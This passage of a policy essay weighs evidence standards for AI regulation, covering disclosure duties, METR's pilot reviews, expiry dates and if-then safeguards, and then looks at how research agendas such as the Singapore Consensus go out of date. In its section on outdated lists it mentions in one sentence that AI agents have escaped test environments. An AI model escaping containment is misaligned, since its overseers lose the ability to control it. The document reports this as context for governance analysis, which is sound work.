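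One work they criticize is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wrote that "highly committal" policies should rest on risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues call the article's milestones too vague to act on and complain that five of its authors did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

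Casper and colleagues could support nearly all of what supporters of Bommasani's position propose. Both sides want policy to produce evidence as well as follow it, and both warn that industries have used scientific doubt to delay regulation. Bommasani's supporters would encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who break a company's terms of service in good faith.

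The two positions can even follow from the same principle. Suppose a rule costs *C* and would save *B* if the risk is real. It is worth adopting when the probability that the risk is real exceeds *C*/*B*. If a danger would do $1 billion of harm, a ban that costs $200 million and prevents all of it is worth adopting when that probability is above 20%. For a reporting duty that costs $2 million and helps a government prevent a tenth of the harm, the threshold is only 2%, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

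The remaining dispute is mostly about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This is less reassuring for companies that have made no such promises, although a legal duty would change those companies most. Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

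Neither side can assume that the public interest will decide the matter. Carvão and colleagues describe the economist George Stigler's argument that regulated companies tend to capture regulation because they have far more at stake than any individual voter. Those stakes also give companies a reason to lobby for delay.

### Acting while the question is open

A government has several options between a ban and doing nothing.

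Disclosure duties impose the smallest burden, but someone has to check that people comply. The *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking* required its authors to deposit their data. According to a 2006 study that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe, only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had an archive entry did, and just 14 of 62 empirical studies could be replicated. AI companies have a stronger reason than economists to withhold information. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in court. A duty to hand over existing documents would encourage companies to write less down, so the law also has to require them to create the records. Bengio and colleagues are still unsure how useful the new disclosure and incident-reporting rules will be in practice, because the rules are so recent.

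Pilots test a method before anyone has to rely on it. METR reviewed one Anthropic report in 2025, then examined four companies in early 2026, and by October had staff working inside Anthropic. The pilots showed that rivals would let the same outsider see their most capable internal models, which few people could have assumed beforehand. But every company had volunteered, so the pilots provide little evidence of how well such reviews would work on a company that wanted to hide something.

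An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it helps only if they have evidence of the rule's effects by then. In 1994 the United States banned the sale of many new semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years. Those made before the ban stayed legal, and so many remained in circulation that researchers evaluating the ban for the Justice Department said in 2004 that it was too early to judge its effect on gun crime definitively. The ban lapsed that September with its effect still uncertain. A temporary ban on publishing certain model weights would face the same problem, because copies released earlier would continue to circulate. Before choosing an expiry date, legislators should ask how long a study would need to detect an effect, and pay for the study at the start.

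Rules triggered by stated findings, often called if-then commitments, let people who disagree about the future agree on a response. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help novices make biological weapons can still agree to strong safeguards if tests show that it does. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule the danger out. Under this kind of rule, a poor test leads to more caution, whereas a rule that requires proof of danger may never take effect if the test is poor. The drawback is that some harmless models get expensive safeguards, and the later laboratory trial with novices was too small to show whether the models safeguarded in 2025 were harmless. The companies also judged for themselves whether their tests had ruled out the danger, and Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept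 a risk before release.

The choice among these depends on what is not yet known. Disclosure suits a problem whose size nobody knows, and a pilot suits a method that nobody has tried in practice. An expiry date helps when a rule might be harmful or useless. A trigger is best for a danger that might arrive, provided someone independent can say whether it has. A government can also combine them, for instance in a reporting duty that expires after five years unless an evaluation finds that regulators used the reports.

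### How lists go out of date

An answer that was right last year may be wrong today, and a question may no longer matter because the technology or the law has changed. A published paper doesn't include changes that happen after its release. Reuel and colleagues posted the revised version of their catalogue on 16 April 2025. Since then, California's law on frontier AI has taken effect, AI agents have escaped from test environments, and outside evaluators have started working in AI companies' offices.

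The catalogue also has an online repository of open questions and resources, which can change without a new paper. In their summary for policy readers, Reuel and colleagues don't say who is responsible for updating the repository or how to mark a question as closed. The risk-management catalogue has a "living" online repository too. It sorts problems into those on which scientists lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people know what to do but don't do it. This helps with maintenance, because more research will not close a problem of the last kind.

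The Singapore Consensus instead stays current by publishing new editions. Scientists, companies and government institutes met in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and published an edition after each meeting. The first covered three areas of research: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The second, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added a fourth, on making society more resilient to failures and misuse. Each edition is dated, so readers can see how old it is, but the 2026 edition's summary of key updates lists new priorities and no retired ones.

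The Singapore Consensus comes closest to settling a question in its section on child safety. It describes the science there as comparatively mature and says the main obstacles are standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. It also says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A funder should therefore spend less on inventing new detectors of abusive images and more on getting companies to use existing ones, while still paying for research on safeguards that survive modification.

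Volunteers also maintain lists. The *list of lists of project ideas in ai safety* on the forum LessWrong collects other people's catalogues, and readers are invited to suggest additions and corrections. It usually leaves out anything older than 2024. That keeps it manageable, but age is a crude test, since it would exclude Dafoe's 2018 agenda, whose question about how outsiders could observe that a system is safe is still open.

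A better-maintained list would include each question's status, the date of its last review, the best evidence so far, and which of the five checks that evidence has passed. It would also include the events that would reopen the question, such as a published attack or a new generation of models. The work would be modest. If each review took half a day, reviewing all 101 questions in the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues twice a year would take 101 working days, or a little under half of one researcher's time.
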